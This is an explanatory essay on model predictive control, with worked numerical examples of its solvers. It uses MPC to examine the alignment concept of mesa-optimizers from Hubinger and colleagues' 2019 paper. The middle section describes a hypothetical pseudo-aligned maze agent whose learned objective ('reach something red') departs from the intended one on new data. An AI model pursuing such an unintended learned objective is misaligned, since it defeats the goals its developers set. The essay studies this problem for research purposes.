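# Model predictive control as an example of explicit internal search

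## Controllers that plan and systems that optimize

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method for running machines and industrial processes by computer. The controller contains a model of the system it controls. It uses the model to predict where different sequences of future actions would lead, and it picks the sequence with the best predicted result, as scored by an objective function. Then it carries out only the first action, takes a new measurement and repeats the calculation. Engineers first used the method in oil refineries and chemical plants in the 1970s, and it now also steers robots and heats some homes.

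Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a different reason to care about MPC. Some worry that training could produce a neural network that searches internally for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal might differ from the one its developers intended. Such a search would be hard to find among the numbers that make up the network, whereas in MPC an engineer has written the search out in full.

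### A thermostat, with and without prediction

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. For a thermostat, the plant is the house together with its furnace. An action is anything the controller can do to the plant, which here means turning the furnace on or off. A disturbance is anything else that affects the temperature. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois list doors opening and closing, the weather, and the number of people in the house. The plant's state is the set of quantities that, together with later actions and disturbances, determine how the plant will develop. Here the state is the room's temperature and, in a more careful treatment, the temperature of the walls as well.

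Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a thermostat on a morning when it is 50°F outside. At 6 a.m. the setpoint, or desired temperature, jumps from 55°F to 65°F. The sensor now reads below the setpoint, so the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. The furnace shuts off when the room is slightly above 65°F and comes on again when the room drifts slightly below it, and this cycle repeats for the rest of the day. This is feedback, because the measured result of earlier actions determines the next one. A plant and a controller connected in this way form a closed loop.

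Simple feedback can greatly reduce the effect of a disturbance without any information about the disturbance itself. Pearson compares two simplified cruise controls for a car that should travel at 65 mph. One sets the throttle from the desired speed alone and ignores the speedometer, and the car loses 5 mph on a 1% uphill grade. The other adjusts the throttle in proportion to the gap between desired and measured speed, and the car loses about 0.05 mph on the same hill, though the controller has no information about the grade. This second controller also runs about 0.6 mph slow on level ground, which the designer can correct by raising the reference speed slightly.

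An ordinary thermostat likewise contains no model of the house. Its designer needed at least a rough one to choose a furnace that can outpace the heat loss on the worst day of the year and to keep the sensor away from the fireplace. The thermostat contains none of that reasoning, so the same device works in many different houses.

Plain feedback is limited because it responds to errors that have already occurred. Pearson compares it to driving in thick fog, when the driver can see only the few feet of road in front of the car. Looking farther ahead is a form of predictive control.

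Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a thermostat to illustrate how looking ahead could help a controller. A room is at exactly the right temperature, but a crowded party is about to start, and the guests' body heat will warm the room a lot. The room has a heater but no air conditioning. An ordinary thermostat can only leave the heater off once the room is too warm, so the room ends up 10 degrees too hot. A predictive thermostat, which might have a camera and a model that has learned that cocktail glasses usually precede a rise in temperature, could let the room cool to 2 degrees below the setpoint before the party, so that the guests warm it to only 8 degrees above.

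Whether that is an improvement depends on how the controller scores discomfort. Suppose the penalty is the square of the error, added up over the two moments:

- with no early action, 0² + 10² = 100;
- with 2 degrees of early cooling, 2² + 8² = 4 + 64 = 68.

The second plan has the lower total penalty, even though it makes the room less comfortable at first. If every degree of early cooling takes a degree off the later peak, then cooling by c degrees gives a total penalty of c² + (10 − c)², which is lowest at c = 5, where it equals 50. If the penalty is the number of degrees without squaring, the total is 10 for every c from 0 to 10, and early cooling gains nothing. The two cases differ only in the penalty formula, since the room, the guests and the prediction are the same.

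The prediction can also be wrong. If the guests cancel and the heater brings the room straight back to the setpoint, the controller incurs a penalty of 4 for no benefit. If the party happens with probability p, cooling the room early by 2 degrees has an expected penalty of 4 + 64p, compared with 100p for doing nothing. Cooling early therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever p is above 1/9.

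Besides a model and a penalty, the thermostat needs a long enough horizon, the number of future steps a plan covers. If the horizon ends before the first guest arrives, the calculation includes the energy used for early cooling but none of the benefit, so the controller will leave the room as it is.

A simple thermostat with a bimetallic strip and a pair of electrical contacts works well enough in most living rooms, but heating can also be controlled predictively. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes MPC as a mature strategy for heating and cooling buildings, with numerous field demonstrations. Some of these controlled radiant floor heating, and others were meant to cut costs as electricity prices changed. Developing the model and installing the system still take a lot of effort, and few of the tests have lasted more than a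 month in an occupied home.

### From refineries to robots

The first industrial users of MPC had a financial reason to adopt it. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) explains that the most profitable way to run a unit in a refinery or chemical plant is often at the point where several limits meet, such as a maximum temperature and a fully open valve. The controller has to hold the process close to those limits without crossing them, and prediction lets it act before a violation occurs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds that MPC was practical in these plants because chemical processes change slowly, so even the computers of the 1970s could finish the optimization before the next action was due.

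The idea predates its use in industry. Qin and Badgwell point to a "moving horizon" controller that Propoi described in 1963, and to a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus that sets out the procedure of measuring, computing a course of action, using its first portion and measuring again. Industry made the idea work on real equipment. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, described his version, later called dynamic matrix control, in a 1969 PhD proposal. According to *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025), he was able to test it in 1973, when a strike left him locked inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months. He managed the catalytic cracking department at the time and, by his own account, did not need anyone's permission.

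In France, Jacques Richalet developed a rival program called IDCOM in the same year. Skogestad (2025), in *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*, thinks it unlikely that either man knew of the other's work before 1979, and notes that both programs are still used in industry. Richalet and his coworkers reported an early gain of $150,000 a year from a single refinery column. By 2010 Cutler was describing a controller for an ammonia plant in Saudi Arabia that adjusted 41 variables to steer 160 others. It ran every ten seconds, and each calculation took less than half a second.

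Faster computers have since taken the method well beyond slow processes. Qin and Badgwell already found it in food processing, cars and aerospace, and Gammelli and colleagues report that robots may now solve the optimization problem tens or hundreds of times a second. Plain feedback remains more common. Its standard form is PID control, which works from the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The International Federation of Automatic Control surveyed its industry committee of about 80 people, most of whom have spent their careers in industry. In the published results (IFAC, 2019), 62% rated the current impact of MPC as high, compared with 91% for PID. Looking five years ahead, 85% expected MPC to have a high impact and 78% expected the same of PID. The respondents were control specialists judging their own field, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

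### What makes a system an optimizer

Unlike an ordinary thermostat, which follows a fixed rule, a predictive one compares possible futures. Alignment researchers have drawn a related distinction for systems of any kind. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for candidates that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The search space may consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar.

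The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search. The optimizer was the human designer, who searched through possible tools for holding water in a bottle and settled on the cap. Likewise, training has optimized most image-classification networks for low error, but they generally do no optimizing of their own.

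In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger defended defining optimization by a system's internals, even though behavior is much easier to observe. He argued that two networks may act identically throughout training while one searches for ways to satisfy an objective and the other runs on a collection of heuristics, and that they may then act very differently in a new situation. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that training mostly selects for behavior, so a behavioral definition might be easier to reason with. Hubinger agreed that training mostly selects for behavior, but replied that when two networks behave the same way in training, behavior cannot explain why training produced one and not the other. The explanation has to come from the inductive biases of the training process, meaning its tendency to arrive at some kinds of solution more readily than others, and those biases act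 on the network's internals.

This seems right as far as it goes, but the definition rests on an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that push the world in a consistent and unsafe direction, and they assume that systems with internal search can be expected to have coherent objectives of that sort. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this.

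Training is itself a search. A procedure such as gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters so that the network scores better on some measure. The paper calls this procedure the base optimizer, and the measure the base objective. Usually the result is an algorithm that does its job without searching. If the base optimizer finds an algorithm that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that algorithm a mesa-optimizer (the paper takes "mesa" as the Greek opposite of "meta", so below instead of above). The criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. It is whatever criterion the base optimizer found that produced good performance in training, not one that a programmer specified. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a search, not a small agent inside the network.

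A system's behavioral objective is the objective that its behavior appears to optimize. More formally, it is what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring goals from actions, would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, but it can be trivial and uninformative. For example, the bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which it does perfectly.

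The paper uses biological evolution as its large-scale illustration. Evolution selects organisms, roughly speaking, for how well they pass on their genes. Plants do this through heuristics that evolution has selected. Human brains also plan, and they plan for things other than spreading their genes, as when someone decides not to have children. In the paper's terms, evolution is a base optimizer, and brains are mesa-optimizers whose objectives differ from evolution's. The authors present this as an analogy and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

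### The agent and the red doors

In a smaller example of how a mismatch could arise in training, an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors are red and nothing else is, so the agent reaches a door exactly when it reaches something red. Later, the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

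| Where the agent ends up | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| Neither a door nor anything red (training) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue door (new maze) | 1 | 0 |
| Red object that is not a door (new maze) | 0 | 1 |

The training rows are identical in both columns, so the reward doesn't favor either objective. An observer who watched only the training mazes couldn't tell the objectives apart either. If the agent's own search uses "reach a door", it will go to the blue door, and Hubinger and colleagues would call it robustly aligned. If the search uses "reach something red", the agent is pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective matched the base objective on past data but differs from it on new data. After training ends, the base objective no longer influences what the agent does.

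The pseudo-aligned agent navigates the new maze as well as before but goes to the wrong thing. On AXRP, Hubinger used a similar example to separate failures of capability from failures of objective. The agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then encounters larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It might get lost in the larger mazes, solve them and go to the exit, or solve them and go to the arrow. Hubinger is concerned with the last case, where the agent's skill carries over but the intended objective does not. Both examples are thought experiments, so they show that such a mismatch is possible but not how often training produces one.

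Anyone can find the predictive thermostat's objective by reading the penalty in its program. Changing that penalty from squared degrees to plain degrees takes one edit. The red-door agent, if it searches at all, has no line of code that states its objective. If MPC is the plain case of internal search, what can researchers learn from its objective, model and horizon about search that arises in training?

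## How the controller searches at each step

Every time it has to act, an MPC controller solves an optimization problem. The unknowns are the actions in the plan, u₀, u₁ and so on up to u_(N−1), where N is the horizon. The controller chooses them to make this total as small as possible:

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V(x_N)

Here x₀ is the state the controller has just measured, and x₁ to x_N are the states it predicts. ℓ is the stage cost, the penalty for each predicted step. V is the terminal cost, a penalty on the last predicted state that stands in for everything after the horizon. Each predicted state must follow from the previous state and action according to the model: x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k). The plan must also respect any limits on actions or states.

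Sacks and Boots (2022), in *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control*, write the total in this general form. *Model Predictive Control on Analogue Hardware* (2026) gives the typical version, in which the stage cost is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the plant's outputs and their desired values, and between the actions and their desired values. The weights set how much each kind of error counts relative to the others.

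### The loop around the search

The algorithm that finds the plan is the solver, and the controller runs it inside a loop:

1. Measure the state of the plant.
2. Solve the problem above, starting from that state.
3. Apply the first action of the plan.
4. Shift the rest of the plan forward by one place, fill the gap at the end, and keep the result as a starting guess.
5. Return to step 1.

The plan always covers the next N steps, so its end moves forward as time passes, which is why engineers call the method receding-horizon control. Each plan is a fixed list of actions that does not adjust to later measurements. The controller incorporates feedback by computing a new plan from each new state.

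Engineers call the guess in step 4 a warm start. It works because two consecutive problems share all their actions except the first of the old plan and the last of the new one. To guess that last action, the drone controller in *OCP-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking* (2026) uses the action that the desired flight path requires at that point, while *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the output of a simple feedback rule. The solver then revises the guess.

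A solver can need far fewer iterations when it starts from the previous step's solution. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) reports a test in which a controller ran for 60 steps and solved a problem with 440 variables at each one. The solver needed a median of 13 iterations when it started from scratch and 3 when it started from the previous solution, whether or not that solution had been shifted.

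When a solver stops before it has finished, the warm start also affects the quality of the plan. In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) tested a solver that makes only a few updates per decision. It completed 140 of 216 simulated pushing tasks when it reused the old plan, but only 63 when it discarded the plan after every decision. However, Sacks, Rana and colleagues (2023) warn in *Deep Model Predictive Optimization* that after a large disturbance a warm start can bias the solver towards a poor solution, because the new problem no longer resembles the old one.

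### A worked example

Take a plant whose state is a single number x. At each step the state doubles and the action adds to it:

x_next = 2x + u

Without any action, the state moves farther and farther from zero. The stage cost is x² + u², which penalizes both distance from zero and control action. The terminal cost is zero, the horizon is N = 3, and the measured state is x = 1. The model uses the same equation as the plant.

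To score a plan, the controller runs the model forward and adds up the stage costs. The plan (0, 0, 0) gives predicted states of 1, 2 and 4 at the three steps, for a total of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. Other plans do better:

| Plan (u₀, u₁, u₂) | States at the three steps | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 4 | 21 |
| (−2, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| (−1.5, −0.5, 0) | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 |

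Working backwards from the last step proves that the plan in the last row is optimal. The last action affects only the state after the horizon, which is not included in the cost, so u₂ should be 0. The cost from the second step onwards is then x₁² + u₁² + (2x₁ + u₁)², which is smallest at u₁ = −x₁, where it equals 3x₁². The first action therefore has to minimize x₀² + u₀² + 3(2x₀ + u₀)², which gives u₀ = −1.5x₀ and a total cost of 4x₀². For x₀ = 1, the first action is −1.5 and the total cost is 4.

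The controller applies −1.5 and keeps the other two actions only as a starting guess for the next search. The model predicts that the next state will be 0.5. Suppose a disturbance pushes the plant to 0.6 instead. The controller measures 0.6, solves again and gets the plan (−0.9, −0.3, 0), with a cost of 1.44. It applies −0.9, where the old plan had −0.5. The disturbance accounts for only part of the change, because the new plan also extends one step further into the future.

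If zero fills the last place, the warm start here is the shifted plan (−0.5, 0, 0). From a state of 0.6, this plan has a cost of 3.06, which is well above the minimum of 1.44 but below the 7.56 for starting with all zeros.

Working backwards by hand is easy with one state and no limits, but real controllers need a general method. The choice of method depends mostly on the form of the model and the cost function.

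### Quadratic programming

If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is a sum of squares, the problem is a quadratic program. For the example plant, substituting the model into the cost gives a formula in the actions alone:

1 + u₀² + (2 + u₀)² + u₁² + (4 + 2u₀ + u₁)² + u₂²

Plotted over all possible plans, this is a bowl with a single lowest point. At that point the slope in every direction is zero, which gives one linear equation per action:

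- 12u₀ + 4u₁ + 20 = 0
- 4u₀ + 4u₁ + 8 = 0
- 2u₂ = 0

The solution is (−1.5, −0.5, 0), as before. Without limits, solving these equations is the whole job.

Now suppose that no action can be below −1 or above 1. One common kind of solver, an active-set method, starts with a guess about which actions in the best plan will be at a limit, then corrects the guess. If the first guess is that none will be, the solver gets u₀ = −1.5, which is not allowed. It then fixes u₀ at −1 and solves the remaining equations, which give u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 0. To check whether fixing u₀ was right, it calculates the slope of the cost with respect to u₀ at this plan, which is 12(−1) + 4(−1) + 20 = 4. Raising u₀ would therefore increase the cost, and u₀ cannot go any lower, so the plan (−1, −1, 0), with a cost of 5, is the best one allowed.

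With the limit included in the problem, the solver compensates for the weaker first action with a stronger second one. Cutting off the original plan at the limit would instead have given (−1, −0.5, 0), which has a cost of 5.5.

The solver stores one plan and, for each limit, a number measuring how much the cost would fall if that limit were slightly looser. For the lower limit on u₀, this number is 4, the slope just calculated. The solver revises the plan anywhere from a few to a few dozen times. Because the cost is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, the final plan is the true minimum, up to numerical precision. This is the strongest guarantee any method here offers, but it applies to the problem as written, and the plant may behave differently.

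Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives a more physical example, in which a cart drives towards a target near a wall. The state is the cart's position and velocity, the action is its acceleration, and the constraints limit the acceleration and the clearance from the wall. At each step the controller measures the positions of the cart and the wall, solves a quadratic program and applies the first acceleration in the resulting plan. If the wall moves closer, the next plan may have the cart brake earlier or back away.

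Replanning can't help if the cart is already going too fast to stop in time. At 1 metre per second, with brakes that can slow it by 2 metres per second every second, the cart needs 0.25 metres to stop. If it is 0.15 metres from the required clearance, no plan satisfies the limits. The example plant has the same problem when its actions can't go below −1. From x = 1 the controller can hold the state there, but from any higher value the state grows whatever the controller does.

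Most robots have nonlinear models, so a common approach is to approximate the problem by a quadratic program near the current plan, solve that, and repeat from the improved plan. Lee describes a walking humanoid whose controller makes this approximation only once per update and stops the inner solver after a fixed number of iterations. It also enforces the limits on most joint torques only for the first two steps of the plan, which are closest to being carried out. The resulting plans are unlikely to be exact minima, but Lee reasons that an adequate plan delivered quickly can be more useful than a precise one, especially since the prediction contains errors anyway.

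### Gradient descent through the model

If the model is a neural network, the total cost is rarely a bowl-shaped function of the actions, and the controller can't find the best plan by solving a small set of equations. But it can still improve a plan step by step. It starts with some plan, runs the model forward to get the cost, and calculates how a slight change to each action would affect that cost. It then adjusts each action slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats the process with the new plan.

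For the example plant, starting from (0, 0, 0), the slopes are 20, 8 and 0. If each action moves by 0.1 times its slope, the plans run as follows:

- (0, 0, 0), cost 21
- (−2, −0.8, 0), cost 6.28
- (−1.28, −0.48, 0), cost 4.31
- (−1.55, −0.58, 0), cost 4.04

With a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the first update would give the plan (−4, −1.6, 0), which has a cost of almost 55, and the plans would get steadily worse.

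A controller that plans by gradient descent adjusts the actions and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights. A robot running such a controller can therefore be trained by gradient descent and also use it each time it moves.

In *Learning Awareness Models*, Amos, Dinh and colleagues (2018) built a controller of this kind for a simulated robotic hand with 13 motors. The controller's model predicts 132 sensor readings. At each iteration, the solver runs the model forward, computes the cost and its gradient, and takes a step with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. It then adjusts the plan so that every action lies between −1 and 1 and no action differs from the one before by more than 0.1. The next decision starts from the shifted plan.

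The solver stores a single plan and the slopes of the cost at that plan, plus running averages if it uses Adam, and evaluates one plan per iteration. It finds the true minimum if the cost function is bowl-shaped. Otherwise it may stop at a local minimum, a plan that no small change would improve. Suppose a robot has to get around an obstacle and its first plan passes on the left. Small changes can smooth that path, but reaching a shorter route on the right would require passing through plans that hit the obstacle, so the solver stays on the left.

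### Sampling and the cross-entropy method

A third option is to try a lot of plans. This needs no slopes, so the cost may have jumps in it and the model can be a simulator that the solver can only run. The cross-entropy method is a popular version. It keeps an average and a spread for every action in the plan, and each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of plans at random around the current averages.
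2. Run each plan through the model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few, known as the elites.
4. Set the new averages and spreads to those of the elites.

Here is one round for the example plant, with six invented draws around an average of 0 and a spread of 1.

| Plan drawn | Cost | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (−1.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 7.03 | no |
| (0.4, −0.9, −0.2) | 22.98 | no |
| (−0.8, −1.1, 0.1) | 5.99 | yes |
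| (1.1, 0.2, −0.6) | 53.18 | no |
| (−1.7, 0.6, −0.3) | 5.87 | yes |
| (−0.1, −0.5, 0.9) | 16.57 | no |

The average of the two elites is (−1.25, −0.25, −0.1), which has a cost of 4.76, lower than any of the six plans. The spreads for the three actions shrink from 1 to 0.45, 0.85 and 0.2, so the next batch will fall closer together. The second action keeps the widest spread because the two elites differ most on it. After enough rounds, the draws cluster around one plan.

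The plan the search finds may not be the best one. A small batch can miss good regions, and once the spreads have shrunk, the method has little chance of finding them. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that the method isn't guaranteed to find a global minimum on problems that aren't bowl-shaped, and that it gets harder to apply as the number of possible actions grows.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a closely related method, averages the plans using weights that fall exponentially as cost rises, so low-cost plans influence the average far more than high-cost ones. Some versions discard the worst plans before averaging.

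### The same loop with learned models

In a refinery, engineers supply the model or fit it to measurements. AI researchers often train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what an agent's actions will do. The planning loop is much the same in both cases.

Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters, on recordings of simulated tasks. In one task, PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. One part of the network turns a camera image into a list of 192 numbers, and another part predicts the list after the next five actions. The user specifies the goal with an image. There are no stage costs, only a terminal cost, which is the squared distance between the predicted list at the end of the plan and the list for the goal image.

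The solver uses the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 plans per round and selecting the 30 best as elites. On PushT it runs for up to 30 rounds, so a full search scores 9,000 plans. Each plan takes five predictions, for a total of 45,000 predictions per decision. The full search finishes in under a second.

LeWorldModel departs from the textbook loop by carrying out all 25 actions of a plan before it looks at the result and plans again. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) ran the cross-entropy method on the same model and found that it solved 90% of PushT trials when it carried out whole plans, but 34% when it replanned after every five actions. The cost function counts only the distance to the goal at the end of the plan, and each new plan puts that end further off, which may explain the drop.

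*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) compares solvers on a single learned model that represents a scene as separate objects. The gradient solver improves one plan three times. The sampling solver, a form of MPPI, takes about ten times as long.

| Controller | Plans per round | Rounds | Steps predicted | Replans after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeWorldModel on PushT | 300 | up to 30 | 5 (25 actions) | 25 actions |
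| LeWorldModel on other tasks | 300 | up to 10 | 5 (25 actions) | 25 actions |
| Slot-MPC with gradients | 1 | 3 | 8 or 15 | 1 action |
| Slot-MPC with sampling | 64 | 5 | 15 | 1 action |

The gradient solver also did far better than sampling, succeeding in 64% of trials against 4% on a button-pressing task and 42% against none on block stacking. These results don't make it the stronger search. Both solvers start from actions proposed by a separate network that Spieler and colleagues trained to imitate expert demonstrations, and without any planning this network already pressed the button in 64% of trials and stacked the blocks in 36%. When the gradient solver had to start from zeros, its success rates fell to 32% and 0%.

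Most of this system's skill came from imitation rather than search. The gradient solver took only three small steps, so it kept most of the plan that the imitating network had proposed. Sampling moved further from that plan, probably to plans for which the model's predictions were poor. With only 50 trials per task, the gain from 36% to 42% on stacking is a difference of three trials.

### Learned solvers

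In all of these controllers, a person wrote the rule the solver uses to improve a plan, but the rule can also be learned. Sacks and Boots started with MPPI and replaced its weighted average with a neural network. The network takes the current averages and spreads, along with the costs of the sampled plans, and outputs new averages and spreads. They trained it to imitate an MPPI controller that used many more samples, so that it would learn to produce better plans from few samples.

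Sacks, Rana and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both the update rule and the shift that produces the warm start. On a real quadrotor flying zigzag paths with sudden turns, their controller cut the tracking error by up to 27% compared with standard MPPI while using a sixteenth of the samples. Their network computes how to change the plan from only the current plan and a list of costs, without the drone's state. When they gave it the state too, it performed less well in new conditions.

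LePlanner, a system by Bansal and colleagues, plans without sampling at decision time. It uses LeWorldModel's predictions and leaves that network unchanged. A second network, with 6.8 million parameters, produces a plan, and LeWorldModel predicts the states the plan would lead to. The second network then takes in those states and their distances from the goal and outputs a correction to the whole plan. After three corrections, the controller carries out the first five actions and plans again. Each decision takes 20 predictions, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy method.

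Bansal and colleagues picked their headline result of 98% on PushT from eleven sets of trials, which averaged 94.5%. Chen tested the released version on 16 other PushT scenes, and it solved all of them with less than six seconds of planning in total. An Adam solver with 32 updates per decision solved 7 and took 218 seconds. A version of the cross-entropy method solved 2, though Chen gave it a smaller budget than the published LeWorldModel setup uses and had it replan more often.

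Chen's own learned solver is small, with 1,505 parameters, and solved 8 of the 16 tasks. In a separate test, he varied the number of updates it made at one decision. Extra updates never turned a failure into a success. In one scene they produced plans that had a lower predicted cost but still failed, because of a problem in the model or the cost rather than in the solver's ability to minimize.

Chen's solver and LePlanner also differ in which plan they return. Chen's solver records the predicted cost of each plan it scores and returns the plan with the lowest. LePlanner returns the plan it has after the third correction, even if an earlier one scored better. Its training used the distance to the goal, which it still takes as an input, but the program never compares plans to choose between them.

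## Whether predictive control meets the definition of an optimizer

Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer needs a space of options, a process that searches it, an objective represented inside the system, and an output picked because it scores well. The controller in the worked example seems to qualify easily:

- Its options are plans, in this case every possible triple (u₀, u₁, u₂).
- Its solver looks for the plan with the lowest total cost.
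- The formula for that cost is part of the program.
- The controller applies −1.5 because the cheapest plan it found begins with −1.5.

Hubinger and colleagues would presumably count model predictive control (MPC) as an optimizer, since they give planning algorithms as an example, alongside the learning algorithms that train neural networks. But they mean planning algorithms in general. MPC controllers use very different solvers from one another, and for some of these the case for calling the controller an optimizer is weaker than it looks.

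### Where the options are

Some controllers have a literal list of options. In *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020), the controller samples action sequences at each step and simulates each one in a learned model. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to an estimate of the final state's value, then carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

The plant itself doesn't compare options, since it goes through only one sequence of states and can't go back to try another. *Selection vs Control* (2019), which the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote in response to the definition, uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of process. A selection process can try an option, evaluate it and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, and each action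 affects what it can do next.

MPC involves both selection and control. The controller as a whole gets one attempt at running the plant, but its solver can score candidate input sequences such as (0, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) before the controller applies any input. Demski describes chess programs in the same way, since every move counts towards winning or losing and the program chooses each one by examining many alternatives. Demski considers this kind of search the best way known to build very powerful controllers.

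John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, separates the two cases by what the search runs on. In his example from *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), someone searches a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They could compare the rocks on a balance, keeping the best so far, or weigh each rock once, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and make the same comparisons there. The procedure is identical, but the first search runs on the world and the second on a map of it. The map takes more work to make and can contain errors, but it can be reused for later questions, such as which rock is lightest.

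In these terms, an MPC controller searches a map. Wentworth also counts thermostats as optimizers that search the territory, so his use of the word is broader than the 2019 definition.

In *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint calls MPC a "two-level adaptive system". A thermostat or PID controller has one level, a feedback loop that adjusts its actions in response to measurements. MPC has a second loop inside the first, in which the solver adjusts a plan in response to its predicted results. Only the inner loop matters for the 2019 definition. If an engineer replaced it with a fixed rule, the outer loop would still correct disturbances.

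### Searching without a list

The gradient solver from the previous section repeatedly adjusts one plan and never generates alternatives, so it may not be searching at all. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) notes that people disagree about whether gradient descent is search. Its clearest examples of search, such as the tree searches used in games, generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to narrow down the options.

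The 2019 definition has to include gradient descent, because Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers that search through possible parameters, and the usual learning algorithm is gradient descent. If following a slope weren't searching, training would not be an optimizer, and there would be no base optimizer to produce a mesa-optimizer. Amos and colleagues planned the movements of their robotic hand with Adam, which other researchers use to train networks. Planning with Adam should count as search if training with it does.

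A more direct argument is that the solver can use the slopes at one plan to estimate the costs of all the plans near it. For the example plant, the slopes at (0, 0, 0) are 20, 8 and 0, and the cost is 21. The estimated cost of (−0.01, −0.01, 0) is therefore about 21 − 0.2 − 0.08 = 20.72, and running the model gives 20.7212. The solver has in effect compared the current plan with its neighbors without simulating them one at a time. Demski similarly holds that local search, which moves by small changes, considers fewer options at a time but still has all of them available.

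Listing plans and following slopes also overlap in practice. According to Sacks and Boots, sampling-based controllers use their simulated plans to estimate the slope of the objective, then use that estimate to decide where to sample next.

Sampling raises a different problem because the final plan may be one the controller never scored. In the earlier cross-entropy example, averaging the two elites produced a new plan that happened to be one that would have scored better than any of the six draws. But if half the good plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run into it. The scores still determine the output, which is probably enough for the definition, but they don't guarantee that the output scores well.

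### Solving for the plan directly

The simplest version of MPC, with a linear model, a squared cost and no limits, has the least search-like solver. The controller solves the linear equations shown earlier without proposing, scoring or improving a plan. For the example plant at a general state x, the first equation becomes 12u₀ + 4u₁ + 20x = 0, and solving the equations gives a first action of −1.5x.

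Demski's example of this type is a guided missile, which may use a simple model to track its target and explicit formulas to choose its course. It would then have a model and an objective but no search, so it would have no goal in the 2019 sense, though Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work. MPC without constraints looks much the same when it solves its equations with explicit formulas. One could reply that this is still a search, because the algebra picks the best of infinitely many plans. But the stricter reading seems better, because the word "search" would exclude very little if it covered any calculation that ends at a minimum.

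The objective is also harder to find in these equations. The 20 in the first equation is the sum of 4, from the cost of the second predicted state, and 16, from the cost of the third. Both numbers depend on the cost formula and on the model's rule that the state doubles. If an engineer worked out the equations on paper and typed in only the results, no line of the program would contain the cost formula by itself.

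When the actions have limits, there is again something to search, because the active-set solver described earlier has to work out which actions will be at a limit. Each action can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so three actions allow 27 combinations and twenty allow about 3.5 billion, of which the solver tries only a few.

The active-set method, however, searches through combinations of constraints. NicholasKees and janus argue that people often solve problems this way, by thinking about the constraints that any solution must meet. They warn that a researcher who looks inside a network only for complete candidate solutions could miss such a search. The active-set method is an example of this kind of search that engineers wrote by hand.

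### One improvement per decision

A controller that has to act quickly may stop its solver early. The walking humanoid that Lee describes, for example, approximates its problem only once per update. This raises the question of how little a solver can do and still count as searching.

Suppose the gradient solver for the example plant has a step size of 0.1 and makes one update per decision, discarding its old plan and starting from (0, 0, 0) each time. The slopes at that point are 20x, 8x and 0, where x is the state, so the first action after the update is always −2x. The program runs the model forward, calculates slopes and adjusts the plan, but the resulting action is the same as multiplying the state by −2.

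Part of the objective also has no effect on the one-update solver's output. If an engineer triples the penalty on action, so that the stage cost is x² + 3u², a full search from x = 1 changes its first action from −1.5 to about −1.14, but the one-update solver still gives −2. It measures slopes only at the plan of doing nothing, where the penalty has a slope of zero whatever its weight. This solver is better described as a fixed rule with a roundabout implementation than as an optimizer.

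The result is different if the solver starts from its previous plan, shifted by one place:

| Step | State | Starting guess | Plan after one update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (−2, −0.8, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (−0.8, 0, 0) | (0.16, 0.32, 0) |
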